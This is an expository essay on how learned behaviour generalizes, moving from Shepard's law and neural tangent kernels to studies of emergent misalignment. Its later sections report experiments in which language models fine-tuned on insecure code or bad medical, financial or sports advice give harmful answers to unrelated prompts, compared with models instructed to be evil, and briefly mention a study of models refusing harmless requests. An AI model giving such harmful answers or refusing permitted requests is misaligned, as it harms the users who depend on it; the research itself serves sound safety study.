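Experiments on birds raised under light of almost a single wavelength gave conflicting results. Neil Peterson found flat colour gradients in ducklings, which supported Lashley and Wade, but other experimenters found sloping gradients in chicks and quail raised in similar conditions. Some dimensions seem to be available to some animals from the start, while others emerge only with training. Anyone who measures an animal's similarity metric therefore has to ask which stage of training the measurement applies to.

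### How Shepard recovered distances from mistakes

Wavelength is a physical scale, and there is no reason to expect equal steps along it to look equal to a pigeon. In 1965, Roger Shepard showed that stretching the scale in some places and compressing it in others could give Guttman and Kalish's gradients nearly the same shape. His 1987 paper on a "universal law of generalization" applied the idea much more widely.

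The method starts with errors. Suppose people learn a name for each of several colours and sometimes mix them up. Let $p_{ij}$ be the rate at which they apply the name of colour $i$ to colour $j$. Shepard combined the errors in both directions and divided by the rates of correct answers:

$$g_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{p_{ij}\,p_{ji}}{p_{ii}\,p_{jj}}}.$$

Suppose people name colour A correctly 80 per cent of the time and colour B 50 per cent. They call B by A's name 20 per cent of the time and A by B's name 10 per cent. Then $g = \sqrt{0.02/0.40} = 0.22$. The division removes the effect of response strength, so if people used A's name half as often for every colour, $p_{AA}$ and $p_{AB}$ would both halve and $g$ would stay the same.

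Next, Shepard placed the colours as points in a space of few dimensions, so that the more easily two colours were confused, the closer together they were. Carstensen, Favila and Frankland (2025), in *Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard's Universal Law of Generalization*, describe this technique, *non-metric multidimensional scaling*, as the usual way to study a psychological space that nobody can observe directly. "Non-metric" means that it uses only the ranking of the pairs. Twelve colours make 66 pairs, but a flat map has only 24 coordinates, so there may be no flat map that reproduces the ranking. In eleven dimensions, some arrangement always reproduces it, because twelve points can all be equally far apart, and tiny shifts can then put the 66 distances in any order. A good fit is therefore informative only if the number of dimensions is small.

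The last step is to plot $g$ against distance on the map. The scaling ensures that the curve falls, but it doesn't determine the curve's shape. Shepard found that the curve was close to an exponential for colours, shapes and speech sounds, with data from people and from pigeons, so one simple function of distance could replace a different physical scale for each kind of stimulus.

### Why the curve should be nearly exponential

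Shepard also explained the shape. When a bird eats an unfamiliar berry and falls ill, it learns that the berry lies in the region of its psychological space that contains the berries that cause illness. It doesn't know how large the region is or where its edges are. How likely is another berry, at distance $d$ from the first, to lie in the region too?

Take a single dimension and a region of length $m$. If the first berry is equally likely to be anywhere inside, the region also covers the second with probability $1 - d/m$, or zero if $d$ exceeds $m$. The bird doesn't know $m$, so the answer has to be an average over possible lengths, where $f(m)$ is the probability density that the bird assigns to length $m$:

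$$g(d) = \int_d^\infty f(m)\left(1 - \frac{d}{m}\right)dm.$$

For one natural choice of density, $f(m) = \frac{m}{\lambda^2}e^{-m/\lambda}$, in which very short and very long regions are both unlikely, this becomes

$$g(d) = \int_d^\infty \frac{m-d}{\lambda^2}\,e^{-m/\lambda}\,dm = e^{-d/\lambda},$$

which is exactly exponential. Other densities give other curves, but differentiating the general formula twice gives $g''(d) = f(d)/d$, which is never negative. So the curve never bends downwards, whatever the bird expects. It falls fastest at the start and then levels off, except in special cases. For instance, if the bird is certain of the length, the curve is a straight line down to zero. Shepard showed that a wide range of expectations give something close to an exponential.

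On this account, breadth depends on what the bird believes about the world. The constant $\lambda$ is half the average region length that the bird expects, so a bird that expects larger regions will generalize more widely. Two birds could share a metric and be equally sure about the first berry, yet avoid different numbers of other berries.

### When the behaviour defines the metric

Suppose pigeons trained on green peck across a wide band of wavelengths, and pigeons trained on yellow across a narrow one. Shepard's method compresses the wavelengths around green until the two gradients match, so the green-trained birds no longer appear to generalize more widely. The gradients alone can't show whether greens look more alike to a pigeon or whether these birds were readier to peck at a colour they could see was new.

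With only one behaviour to fit, the circle closes completely. Let $s$ be the rate on the training case and $p(x)$ the rate on case $x$, and define distance by

$$d(x) = L\ln\frac{s}{p(x)}.$$

Rearranging gives $p(x) = s\,e^{-d(x)/L}$, a perfect exponential. If the model gives bad advice about coughs half as often as about fevers, coughs are at distance $0.69L$. If it gives bad advice about sockets a tenth as often, sockets are at $2.30L$. Had the rates been the other way round, the distances would have been too. Apart from a rate of zero, which would need an infinite distance, only a case with a higher rate than the training case could cause trouble, by getting a negative distance. (The rats that preferred longer panels to the training panel would do this.)

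This is the best case for the strong thesis. With distance defined this way, the reach at a threshold $\theta$ is $L\ln(s/\theta)$ for every behaviour, provided that some case shows the behaviour at exactly the rate $\theta$. If $L$ is also the same for every behaviour, then strength alone determines which behaviour reaches farther, and breadth under this metric is not a separate property from strength.

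Goodman suspected that something like this is true of prediction in general. He wrote in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* that "inductive practice may provide the basis for some canons of similarity", rather than the other way round.

Shepard's own procedure is less circular than this, because one map has to fit the responses to every training stimulus at once. If a response learned to red spreads easily to orange, and one learned to orange spreads easily to yellow, the map can't put red and yellow at opposite ends. Some data won't fit any map, and Amos Tversky's evidence that people judge similarity asymmetrically is a problem for every such map, since a distance is the same in both directions. The procedure can therefore fail, unlike a definition. But when it succeeds, the metric is derived from the same gradients whose widths someone might want to compare.

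### Measuring the metric before the training

Researchers can avoid the circle by estimating distances before the training, or from a different task, and then keeping them fixed. The new behaviour is then not guaranteed to fade smoothly with distance, and two behaviours need not fade at the same speed. $L$ therefore has to be measured, and it can differ between two behaviours of the same strength.

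In *Generalization of motor learning in psychological space*, Poh, Al-Fawakari and colleagues (2021) measured how similar participants found different arm movements before any training. Participants held a robotic handle, with their hand hidden from view, and moved a cursor from the centre of a display to a target. They reached to an "anchor" target and then to a target in another direction, and rated the similarity of the two movements from 1 to 7. After collecting ratings for 45 directions, the experimenters began the training. They rotated the cursor's path by 45 degrees whenever participants reached for the anchor, and participants learned to compensate by aiming to one side, eventually by about 43 degrees. Finally, participants reached in the other directions without seeing the cursor, so that the experimenters could measure how much of the compensation carried over.

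Compensation carried over less the farther a direction was from the anchor, and it fell off in much the same way as the similarity ratings. On average, a participant's ratings accounted for 71 per cent of the variance in how much compensation carried over. Participants gave the ratings before anyone had learned to compensate, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit the results.

Giving the ratings might have influenced the later movements, so Poh and colleagues ran a second group who never rated similarity and only said whether two reaches were the same or different. The first group's average ratings accounted for 80 per cent of the variance in the second group's transfer, while the second group's own same-or-different judgements accounted for only 20 per cent. The second group judged two reaches to be different about half the time when they were only about five degrees apart, yet the compensation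 spread much farther than that. As with Guttman and Kalish's pigeons, the ability to tell two cases apart poorly predicted whether learning would transfer between them.

Two curves that both fall with distance will correlate to some extent, whatever makes them fall. The comparison of 80 with 20 per cent also slightly favours the ratings, because they were a smooth group average and the same-or-different judgements came from individuals. Averaging could hardly have made those judgements a good predictor, though, because they stop varying once the directions are clearly different. Poh and colleagues also rescaled each curve to the same mean and spread before comparing them, so the match is between the curves' shapes and doesn't show that ratings can predict how many degrees of compensation will transfer.

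Still, it answers a doubt that Goodman raised about laboratory maps of similarity. He allowed that if many methods gave closely matching maps, nearness on the map could reasonably be taken as the standard measure of similarity, at least under laboratory conditions. But he saw no way to check the map against ordinary judgements of likeness, and concluded that laboratory results "create rather than reflect" a measure of similarity. Poh and colleagues instead checked participants' ratings against a motor habit that the participants acquired later. If the rating task had merely created the measure, there would be no reason to expect the ratings to predict that habit.

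Similarity ratings also accounted for how learning spread along an arbitrary dimension. In a third experiment, the target stayed in one place but varied in shape, from rounded to spiky, and participants learned to compensate for the rotation when the target was a shape from one end of the range. Ratings of similarity between shapes accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in how the compensation spread to 23 other shapes. Because all the targets were in the same direction, overlap between similar arm movements can't explain why participants compensated less for less similar shapes.

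Distances can also come from a system other than the learner. Carstensen and colleagues used six sets of 120 photographs, of subjects such as animals and furniture. People had rated the similarity of every pair within each set. The researchers then measured the distance between the same photographs in the last hidden layer of 24 neural networks for vision. Rated similarity fell as network distance grew and then levelled off, as Shepard's law predicts, and a curve described the relationship better than a straight line. The network distances also accounted for about 87 per cent of the variance in the distances that the researchers recovered from the human ratings by Shepard's kind of scaling. Distances based on comparing pixels accounted for 8 per cent, which shows that a badly chosen metric can fail this test.

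This evidence has limits. People rated photographs and didn't learn a response to them, so the result concerns similarity more directly than generalization. The high figures are averages over many pairs, and individual pairs were noisier. The best-fitting curve was a Gaussian, which bends downwards at short distances, a shape that Shepard's derivation rules out. The curve may have this shape because the networks tended to place very similar pictures, such as two photographs of giraffes, farther apart than people's ratings would suggest, which would flatten the top of the curve.

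A researcher who estimates a metric in advance must also choose which metric to estimate. In their fourth experiment, Poh and colleagues varied the direction and the shape of the target together. Everyone saw the same sequence of trials, but the experimenters told some participants to attend to direction and others to attend to shape. The instruction strongly affected how the compensation spread, and people attending to shape carried it over according to shape. Two participants with the same training could therefore need different metrics because they were given different instructions. Even carefully collected ratings of direction would have been the wrong ones to use for someone attending to shape.

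## What makes two inputs similar to a neural network?

Poh and colleagues had to ask people how alike two arm movements felt, because nobody knows the rule by which a person's learning spreads. Researchers know this rule for a neural network, because training changes the weights by a formula. The formula also determines how much each change alters the network's output on every other input. Researchers can therefore calculate a measure of similarity between two inputs before training begins, without waiting to see where the behaviour spreads, which avoids the circularity in the animal experiments.

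### How one training step reaches other inputs

Take a network with a single output $f(x)$, the log-odds that it gives bad advice in reply to $x$. The output depends on the network's weights, a long list $\theta$. The *gradient* $\nabla f(x)$ is a list of the same length, and each entry is the rate at which the output on $x$ changes as one weight changes. If every weight changes by a small amount, the output on some other input $x'$ changes by roughly

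$$\Delta f(x') \approx \nabla f(x')\cdot\Delta\theta.$$

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

A training step on $x$ supplies the change in the weights. The usual method, gradient descent, moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the output and to the remaining error:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,r(x)\,\nabla f(x).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that the developers choose, and $r(x)$ is the error on the training example. Under squared loss, the error is the target output minus the current one. If training instead maximizes the log-probability of the bad answer, the error is $1-p(x)$, the distance of the current rate from 100 per cent. Putting the second formula into the first gives

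$$\Delta f(x') \approx \eta\,K(x',x)\,r(x), \qquad K(x',x) = \nabla f(x')\cdot\nabla f(x).$$

$K$ is the *tangent kernel*, introduced by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. The learning rate and the error also scale the step's effect, but they are the same for every $x'$, so only the kernel makes the effect differ from one $x'$ to another. The kernel is large when the two outputs depend strongly on the same weights in the same direction. If they depend on different weights, it is zero and the step doesn't change the output on $x'$. It can also be negative, in which case a step that makes bad advice more likely on $x$ makes it less likely on $x'$.

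A kernel measures similarity, but it also yields a distance, the length of the difference between the two gradients:

$$d(x,x') = \sqrt{K(x,x)+K(x',x')-2K(x,x')}.$$

Unlike one minus the cosine, this distance never makes a detour shorter than the direct route.

### Three sentences and two features

The calculation is easiest for a *linear readout*, in which the features of each input are fixed and training changes only the weights on them. Let $f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x) - 2$, where $\phi(x)$ lists two features of the input, the weights $w$ start at zero, and the $-2$ never changes. The gradient with respect to $w$ is $\phi(x)$, so the kernel for two inputs is the inner product of their features.

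Suppose a request for advice has the features (1.0, 0.2). Its translation into another language has (0.9, 0.3), and a sentence that shares the request's words but not its meaning has (0.1, 1.0). Training uses only the request. One unit of training is enough steps for the learning rate times the error, summed over the steps, to reach 1, so it raises the output for each input by that input's kernel value with the request.

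| Input | Kernel with the request | Rate at the start | After 2 units | After 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 1.04 | 12% | 52% | 90% |
| Translation | 0.96 | 12% | 48% | 86% |
| Same words, other meaning | 0.30 | 12% | 20% | 31% |

All three sentences start at log-odds of −2. The translation's rate stays close to the request's, while the sentence with the same words lags behind, passing 30 per cent only after about 3.8 units, when the request has reached 88 per cent. The kernel and everything else about how the model relates the three sentences stay the same throughout. Yet anyone who counts a case as showing the behaviour at 30 per cent would report that it spread from two cases to three late in training.

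A constant ratio underlies these figures. With one training example and a fixed kernel,

$$\frac{\Delta f(x')}{\Delta f(x)} = \frac{K(x',x)}{K(x,x)},$$

however long the training lasts. The sentence with the same words always moves 29 per cent as far as the request, and the translation moves 92 per cent as far. Longer training makes the behaviour stronger without changing these fractions, so strength and breadth separate cleanly, and nobody has to draw a line between covered and novel cases first. The strong thesis is false in this setting. The ratio is constant only in log-odds, though. Measured in percentage points, the third sentence has moved 20 per cent as far as the request after 2 units and 25 per cent after 4.

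The kernel also depends on which parameters training can change. If training could change the constant −2, every gradient would gain an entry of 1 and every kernel value would rise by 1. The sentence with the same words would then move 64 per cent as far as the request. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the kernel as depending on the current weights and on how the network is parameterized. Developers who fine-tune only some of a model's weights therefore also choose a similarity metric.

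### Neighbours in a trained network

Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) arrived at the same ratio in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* while trying to explain a practical result. They had trained networks to align satellite images with maps of buildings, using maps that were themselves misaligned. After three rounds of training and realigning, the median error was 3.5 pixels, although the training maps were off by 18. One explanation is that label errors average out over similar images. To test this, they needed to know which images count as similar for the network.

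One way to measure how similar two inputs $x$ and $x'$ are to a network is to ask how much its output on $x'$ moves when a training step moves its output on $x$ by a given amount. The ratio of the two changes is $K(x',x)/K(x,x)$. Comparing the outputs themselves is not enough, because two images can get the same output for different reasons. Image retrieval usually compares activations in some other network, but this measures similarity for the wrong network and requires an arbitrary choice of layer.

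This ratio isn't symmetric. If the third sentence had features of (0.2, 2.0), twice as large as before, training on the request would move the third sentence 58 per cent as far as it moved the request, but training on the third sentence would move the request only 15 per cent as far as it moved the third sentence. A distance is symmetric, so it can't represent this ratio or the asymmetric judgements of similarity that Tversky found in people. Charpiat and colleagues therefore mostly use a symmetric version, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 0.99 for the request and its translation and 0.29 for the request and the original third sentence.

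They also prove that, in a simple network, the kernel is a sum over activations:

$$K(x,x') = \sum_i \lambda_i(x,x')\,a_i(x)\,a_i(x').$$

Here $a_i(x)$ is one activation and $\lambda_i$ depends on how strongly the neurons that receive it affect the output on each of the two inputs. Two inputs may therefore have very different activations and still be similar by this measure, if the activations that differ have no effect on the output.

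Charpiat and colleagues first tried the measure on a toy network that learned a wave. When they raised the wave's frequency, the estimated number of similar inputs fell in inverse proportion, as one would expect if a harder task requires finer distinctions. In the satellite network, the images closest to a suburban scene usually showed similar buildings and vegetation, although some of the matches made no obvious sense to a person. Charpiat and colleagues also used the measure to estimate that averaging should shrink the label errors to 0.02 of their original size, about as much as if each image appeared 2,500 times with independent errors. They estimated a further error of 4.4 pixels that averaging would not remove, close to the error they observed in the last round.

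Forcing a network to treat images of the same digit as similar sped up its early learning of handwritten digits. The same method gave little or no improvement on a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, where images within a category vary more. So a human label isn't always a good guide to which inputs a network should treat alike. All these measurements describe a network at one moment, so they give the effect of only the next small training step, not of the many steps in fine-tuning.

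### When examples are learned at different speeds

With more than one training example, the constant ratio can fail even though the kernel stays fixed. Write $K$ for the table of kernel values among the training examples, $f_0$ for the outputs on them at the start and $y$ for their targets. For squared loss and very small steps, Jacot and colleagues give an exact solution, which in this notation is

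$$f_t = y + e^{-Kt}(f_0-y),$$

where $t$ is the amount of training. Adding up the effect of the same steps on a new input $x'$ gives

$$f_t(x') = f_0(x') + k(x')^{\top}K^{-1}\left(I - e^{-Kt}\right)(y-f_0),$$

where $k(x')$ lists the kernel values between $x'$ and each training example and $I$ is the identity matrix. The errors on the training set split into components, each a pattern across the examples that shrinks without changing shape. A component with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, so training removes components with large eigenvalues quickly and may take a very long time over the rest.

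Suppose a network is trained on both the request and its translation, with a target log-odds of 2 (a rate of 88 per cent) for each. The two eigenvalues are 1.93 and 0.0075. The network quickly learns what the two examples have in common, but takes about 260 times as long to learn the small difference between them.

| Input | Rate at $t=5$ | Rate at $t=500$ |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 89% | 88% |
| Translation | 86% | 88% |
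| Same words, other meaning | 38% | 83% |

Between the two columns, the rates on the training examples barely change, with the request's falling slightly, but the rate on the third sentence more than doubles. At $t=5$ the weights are 3.9 and 1.1, so the rates depend mostly on the first feature. The translation has less of that feature than the request, and both examples reach the target exactly only when the weights are nearly equal, at about 3.3 each. The third sentence has a lot of the second feature, so its rate rises as that feature's weight grows.

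Someone who stopped training early would call the behaviour narrow, and someone who trained longer would call it broad, even though the kernel would be the same. Breadth therefore can't be read directly off the kernel, because it also depends on the training set and on when training stops. But this doesn't support the strong thesis, because breadth changed while strength stayed nearly constant.

*Generalization and representational geometry*, Taylor and Ying's tutorial on linear models, describes the prediction in the limit of long training as a sum of training values weighted by the similarity of the new input to each training input. The weights also depend on the factor $K^{-1}$, which corrects for similarity among the training examples themselves. This correction can be large when two training examples are almost duplicates, as they are here.

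### Combinations that never appeared in training

Cases often combine familiar parts in new ways. For a model trained on medicine in English and cooking in Thai, medicine in Thai is such a case. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) worked out what a fixed kernel can do with such combinations. They assumed that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. Medicine in Thai is then as similar to medicine in English as to cooking in Thai.

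They prove that the output on a new input must be a sum of values, one for each component or combination of components that also appeared in training. For inputs with two components,

$$f(z_1,z_2) = f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)+f_{12}(z_1,z_2),$$

and the last term drops out for any pair that training didn't include. The model can memorize any training set by means of the last term, but on new pairs it can only add. A model like this can't learn from "A matches B" and "B matches C" that A matches C, since no sum of separate values for the two items expresses whether they match.

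Even when addition is the right rule, the model may apply it too weakly. In one task, each component stands for a number from −4 to 4 and the correct output is the sum. Training includes every pair in which at least one of the numbers belongs to a chosen set of $p$ numbers, whose average is zero. The model learns these pairs perfectly, but on the others its answers are too small by the factor

$$m = \frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S}.$$

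$S$ measures how strongly the representation encodes each single component rather than the whole pair, and it can't exceed one half. If zero is the only number in the set, the model gives two-thirds of the correct sum on new pairs when $S=0.4$ and a quarter when $S=0.2$. Both models are perfect on the training pairs, so they differ only in how much carries over to new ones. Increasing $p$ to 4 raises the two fractions to 89 and 57 per cent. Lippl and Stachenfeld call the shortfall a "memorization leak", because the model stores part of each answer in the term for the exact pair, which doesn't contribute to the answers for new pairs.

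In very deep networks with random weights and a standard nonlinearity, only the encoding of the whole combination of features remains. The network then becomes a lookup table, similar to an animal Quine imagined that could respond only to exact repetitions.

A second task shows how strongly the outcome can depend on the representation. A context signal determines which of two features gives the right answer, and the hardest version leaves out of training all the combinations where the features conflict in one particular way. Context alone then predicts the answer in two-thirds of the training cases. Some fixed-kernel models learned the intended rule and got every new combination right, while others relied on context, memorized the exceptions and got every new combination wrong. Testing on the training cases would not reveal this difference, which came from the network's depth and type of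 nonlinearity. Both alter how strongly the network represents pairs of components.

The theory concerns models whose features never change, so Lippl and Stachenfeld also tested it on three kinds of image network trained in the ordinary way on pairs and triples of pictures. The networks' outputs for new sums were again too small, but larger training sets brought them closer to the correct values. On the hardest version of the context task, the networks did worse than chance. The theory predicted the direction of these effects but gave no quantitative bounds for the trained networks. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test language models.

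### When training changes the features

A network is in the *kernel regime* when its kernel stays nearly constant during training, and in the *feature-learning regime* when training substantially changes its internal representations. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers, but it varies in any real network. Lippl and Stachenfeld note that large initial weights also favour the kernel regime, while small initial weights or narrow layers favour feature learning.

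A network with one hidden unit is enough to show what feature learning does to the ratio. Let $f(x) = v\,(u\cdot\phi(x)) - 2$, where training can change both $u$, which determines what the hidden unit responds to, and $v$, which passes its activity on to the output. The kernel is now

$$K(x',x) = v^2\,\phi(x')\cdot\phi(x) + (u\cdot\phi(x'))(u\cdot\phi(x)),$$

which changes whenever $u$ or $v$ does. Start with $v=0$ and $u=(0.5, 0.5)$, so that the hidden unit responds equally to both features. At this point, a step on the request moves the sentence with the same words 92 per cent as far as the request. If that fraction held, raising the request's log-odds by 4 would raise the other sentence's by 3.7, to a rate of 84 per cent.

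When the request has risen by 4, the other sentence has in fact risen by only 1.9, or 47 per cent as far. The figure was 54 per cent when the request had risen by 2. It falls because training on the request changes $u$ to about (1.9, 0.8), which makes the hidden unit respond mostly to the feature that the request has. By the end, a further step moves the other sentence only 38 per cent as far as the request. In this example, the extra training made the behaviour stronger but proportionally narrower.

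Feature learning can also broaden a behaviour. If $u$ starts at (0.5, −0.2), the first steps push the other sentence down by a third as much as they push the request up. But by the time the request has risen by 4, the other sentence has risen by 0.6. A metric measured before training can therefore become inaccurate during training, even with a single training example.

### How much the kernel moves in practice

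Whether this matters for language models depends on how much fine-tuning changes the kernel. Two results give reasons to expect only small changes. Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2025), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, show that fine-tuning becomes equivalent to learning with a tangent kernel if a penalty keeps the weights close to their starting values. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable when training starts from a pretrained model, if the network is wide enough. Neither result guarantees that the weights stay close enough in a particular fine-tuning run or that a particular model is wide enough.

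*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) directly measures the kernel among ten inputs while an image model trains for 800 passes through its data. The kernel changes sharply in the first 50 passes and looks the same from about pass 219 onwards. Ten inputs is a very small sample, but the pattern suggests that a network's similarities form early and then settle. That would favour the kernel regime for fine-tuning, because fine-tuning starts with a network that has already had its main training.

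Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, measured the kernel in two language models of about 8 billion weights, Llama3 and Qwen3, during fine-tuning on a financial task. They used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The kernel's overall size changed, but its pattern hardly did. The cosine similarity between the kernel at the start and later in training stayed above 0.99. A change in size affects only the speed of learning, so they argue that the kernel at the start is a reliable guide to the whole run.

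A cosine of 0.99 between two kernels does not guarantee that they produce similar results after long training. If the cosine is at least $1-\epsilon$, each step provably differs from a fixed-kernel step by at most a fraction $\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\epsilon)$ of the largest step that the kernel allows, which is 14 per cent for a cosine of 0.99. The cosine also mainly reflects the largest components. In the example with two training sentences, deleting the slow component would leave a table with a cosine above 0.9999 to the original, yet the third sentence would finish at 36 per cent instead of 84. A high cosine is therefore good evidence about how quickly learned behaviour spreads, but rather poor evidence about what a long training run does to distant cases.

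Wang, Liu and colleagues also used the kernel to choose training data. They added 9,000 general examples with high kernel values to 1,000 examples from a field such as medicine or law. Training on all 10,000 raised Llama3's average score by 8.7 points, compared with 0.8 points for the 1,000 alone. Much of that gap could come from having more data, since randomly chosen general examples also helped. But kernel-based selection beat random selection and other methods, so the kernel seems to capture something about which lessons carry over between subjects.

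### Competing answers

A language model doesn't have one output. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and these probabilities must add up to one. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extended the calculation to this case. After a step on input $x$ with the desired answer $y^*$, the log-probabilities of the possible outputs on $x'$ change by

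$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x') \approx -\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y^*).$$

$G$ is the current probabilities minus the desired ones, so $-G$ takes the place of the error. $K$ is the tangent kernel again, but it is now a table with an entry for each pair of possible outputs. Ren and Sutherland call it a "model-specific similarity measurement". The extra factor $A$ depends only on the current predictions for $x'$ and ensures that when some outputs become more likely, others become less likely.

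A small network that learns handwritten digits illustrates the formula. Training it on a 4 also raises the probability that it labels a similar-looking 9 as a 4. Averaged over many images, the network's predictions show such confusions between 4 and 9, 3 and 5, and 5 and 8.

"Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning" fine-tuned six language models, with between 410 million and 2.8 billion weights, on 5,000 questions with preferred answers. After every 25 updates, it measured the probability the models gave to several kinds of response to 500 of those questions. The probability of the preferred answers rose throughout. Rephrasings of those answers, which the models never saw in training, became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. The same happened to unrelated English sentences. Random strings of words, and the preferred answers with their words scrambled, became less likely from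 the start.

Two effects explain these curves. Learning the preferred answer makes similar responses more likely, by an amount that depends on the kernel. It also makes every response except the preferred answer less likely, because the total probability is fixed. As the model masters the answer, the error shrinks and the first effect weakens until the second outweighs it. If this is right, past a certain point a behaviour can keep getting stronger on the training examples while it weakens on similar ones. The curves fit Ren and Sutherland's expectation that the kernel is large for ordinary English and small for scrambled words, but they don't test the kernel's actual values. The experiment also varied the response and mostly kept the question the same, so it is about which answers are similar, whereas breadth usually concerns which questions are. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which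 studies models that refuse harmless requests, applies the formula to the effect of one prompt on another, but only for the first token of the answer, to keep the calculation manageable.

One kind of response, the preferred answers to *other* questions in the training set, kept rising in probability. Training raises their probability directly whenever their own question appears. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why fine-tuned models sometimes answer one question with facts or phrases that belong to another.

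Behaviour can also spread for reasons that have little to do with similarity. In *direct preference optimization*, training raises the probability of a preferred answer and lowers that of a rejected one. When Ren and Sutherland tried it, nearly every response they tracked became less likely, including the preferred answers. The lost probability went to the outputs that were already most likely under the model. The log-probability of text built from the most likely token at each step rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, a larger rise than ordinary fine-tuning had given the preferred answers. The effect is stronger when the rejected answer is already unlikely. The outputs that gain probability may therefore not resemble any of the preferred answers in the training data.

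## Does closeness inside the model predict where a behaviour spreads?

The tangent kernel gives the effect of one small training step, so it is poorly suited to predicting the result of a whole fine-tuning run. Comparing activations is simpler. If two prompts produce similar activations, what the model learns from one may well carry over to the other. Researchers can measure the activations before the harmful training starts, so that the new behaviour can't influence the distances, much as Poh and colleagues collected similarity ratings before anyone had learned to compensate.

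Li and colleagues did this for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned six language models, with 14 to 32 billion weights, on insecure code or on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, in twelve combinations of model and dataset. Their test prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. To exclude prompts that leave little room for a harmful answer, they drew 2,000 at random, told a small model to answer them in an evil way, and kept the 822 whose answers scored above 50 out of 100 for harmfulness. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave these scores and the later ones.

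Before fine-tuning a model, Li and colleagues recorded its activations at the last token of every prompt and calculated each test prompt's cosine distance from the average of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the model answered each test prompt once. The researchers then sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20 and averaged the harmfulness scores within each group.

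In all twelve combinations, the models gave less harmful answers to groups of prompts farther from the training data. The average Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.73. It was −0.07 for the same models without the harmful fine-tuning, so they had not already been giving worse answers to prompts close to the training data. Two further models from OpenAI also showed the negative trend. It was weaker in the larger one after training on insecure code, perhaps because that model gave few harmful answers.

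### Averages over twenty prompts

A correlation between group averages can be much stronger than the correlation between individual prompts. Suppose that a prompt's score depends on its distance in a straight line, plus noise that varies independently from prompt to prompt, and let $R^2$ be the share of the variance in individual scores that distance accounts for. Averaging over 20 neighbouring prompts hardly changes the trend but divides the variance of the noise by 20. The share for the averages is therefore about

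$$R^2_{\text{groups}} = \frac{R^2}{R^2 + (1-R^2)/20}.$$

If distance accounts for only 5 per cent of the variance among individual prompts, it accounts for 51 per cent among the averages, which is a correlation of 0.72 in magnitude. Li and colleagues report an average Pearson correlation of −0.72, which would fit a correlation of only about −0.22 across individual prompts. The true correlation could well be stronger, because a curved trend, and not only noise, lowers the correlation across averages.

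Averaging is reasonable for drawing a generalization gradient, but a single question's distance may not help much in predicting whether the model will answer it badly.

Li and colleagues also report each result at the layer where the correlation is strongest. With dozens of layers to choose from, the best one will usually show a stronger correlation than a layer fixed in advance. The trend appears at many layers, so this choice didn't create it, but it probably makes the −0.73 correlation somewhat too strong.

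The harmfulness scores are another source of error. When the researchers scored 200 answers by hand, their scores correlated with GPT-5.4's at about 0.60, and two other language models agreed with GPT-5.4 about as well. Random scoring errors would only weaken a correlation with distance. Errors that varied with distance would be more serious because they could produce a correlation. This could happen if GPT-5.4 gave bad advice a higher harmfulness score than an equally harmful poem, and the advice-seeking prompts were closer to the training data.

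### Prompts that leave room for harm

Some prompts may elicit harmful answers from any misaligned model, whatever its training data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* contrasts an open-ended question about a risky financial decision with a request to summarize a passage of mathematics, which is hard to answer harmfully without writing nonsense. A language model rated how much room each prompt left for a misaligned answer, as low, medium or high, without seeing any answers. Fine-tuned models tended to give more misaligned answers to prompts with higher ratings.

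If the prompts that leave the most room for harmful answers also lie close to the training data, distance will predict harm even if closeness has no effect. Li and colleagues checked for this by having GPT-5.4 rate how open-ended each prompt was. More open-ended prompts lay closer to the training data, and this correlation was strong for the medical, financial and sports data but not for insecure code. The results for the four models trained on code are therefore better evidence for distance than those for the other eight. The near-zero correlation between distance and harm in the original models doesn't remove the problem, because those models misbehave too rarely to show which prompts leave room for harm.

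The properties of a prompt alone can help predict how harmless a fine-tuned model's answers to it will be. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen models and gave each test question a harmlessness score averaged over 50 or 100 answers. They also measured how strongly each question's activations from before fine-tuning pointed along 150 random directions. A regression on those 150 numbers explained between 22 and 52 per cent of the variance in harmlessness scores on questions not used to fit it. For 1,414 everyday questions put to a model trained on risky financial advice, the typical prediction error fell from about 26 points to about 20.

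This calculation doesn't use the training data, so it can't show that closeness to them matters. Unlike Li and colleagues' distances, the regression also required training on the fine-tuned model's answers to other questions. Activations from an even earlier version of the model, before its training as an assistant, worked about as well. Zhang and colleagues also found a modest correlation, around 0.3, between how harmless that early version's answers to a question were and how harmless the misaligned model's were. But they point out that the prompts can't explain everything, because the questions on which a model misbehaves also depend on which narrow dataset it was trained on.

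A model told to be evil provides a better control than a well-behaved one. Li and colleagues made this comparison for a different reason, to test whether emergent misalignment is the adoption of a general evil persona. Each of four models answered the full set of 2,000 prompts under three conditions: after fine-tuning on insecure code, in its original state with an instruction to be evil, and in its original state with eight examples of evil answers in the prompt. The table gives the correlation between harmfulness and distance from the insecure-code prompts.

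| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Instruction to be evil | Eight evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
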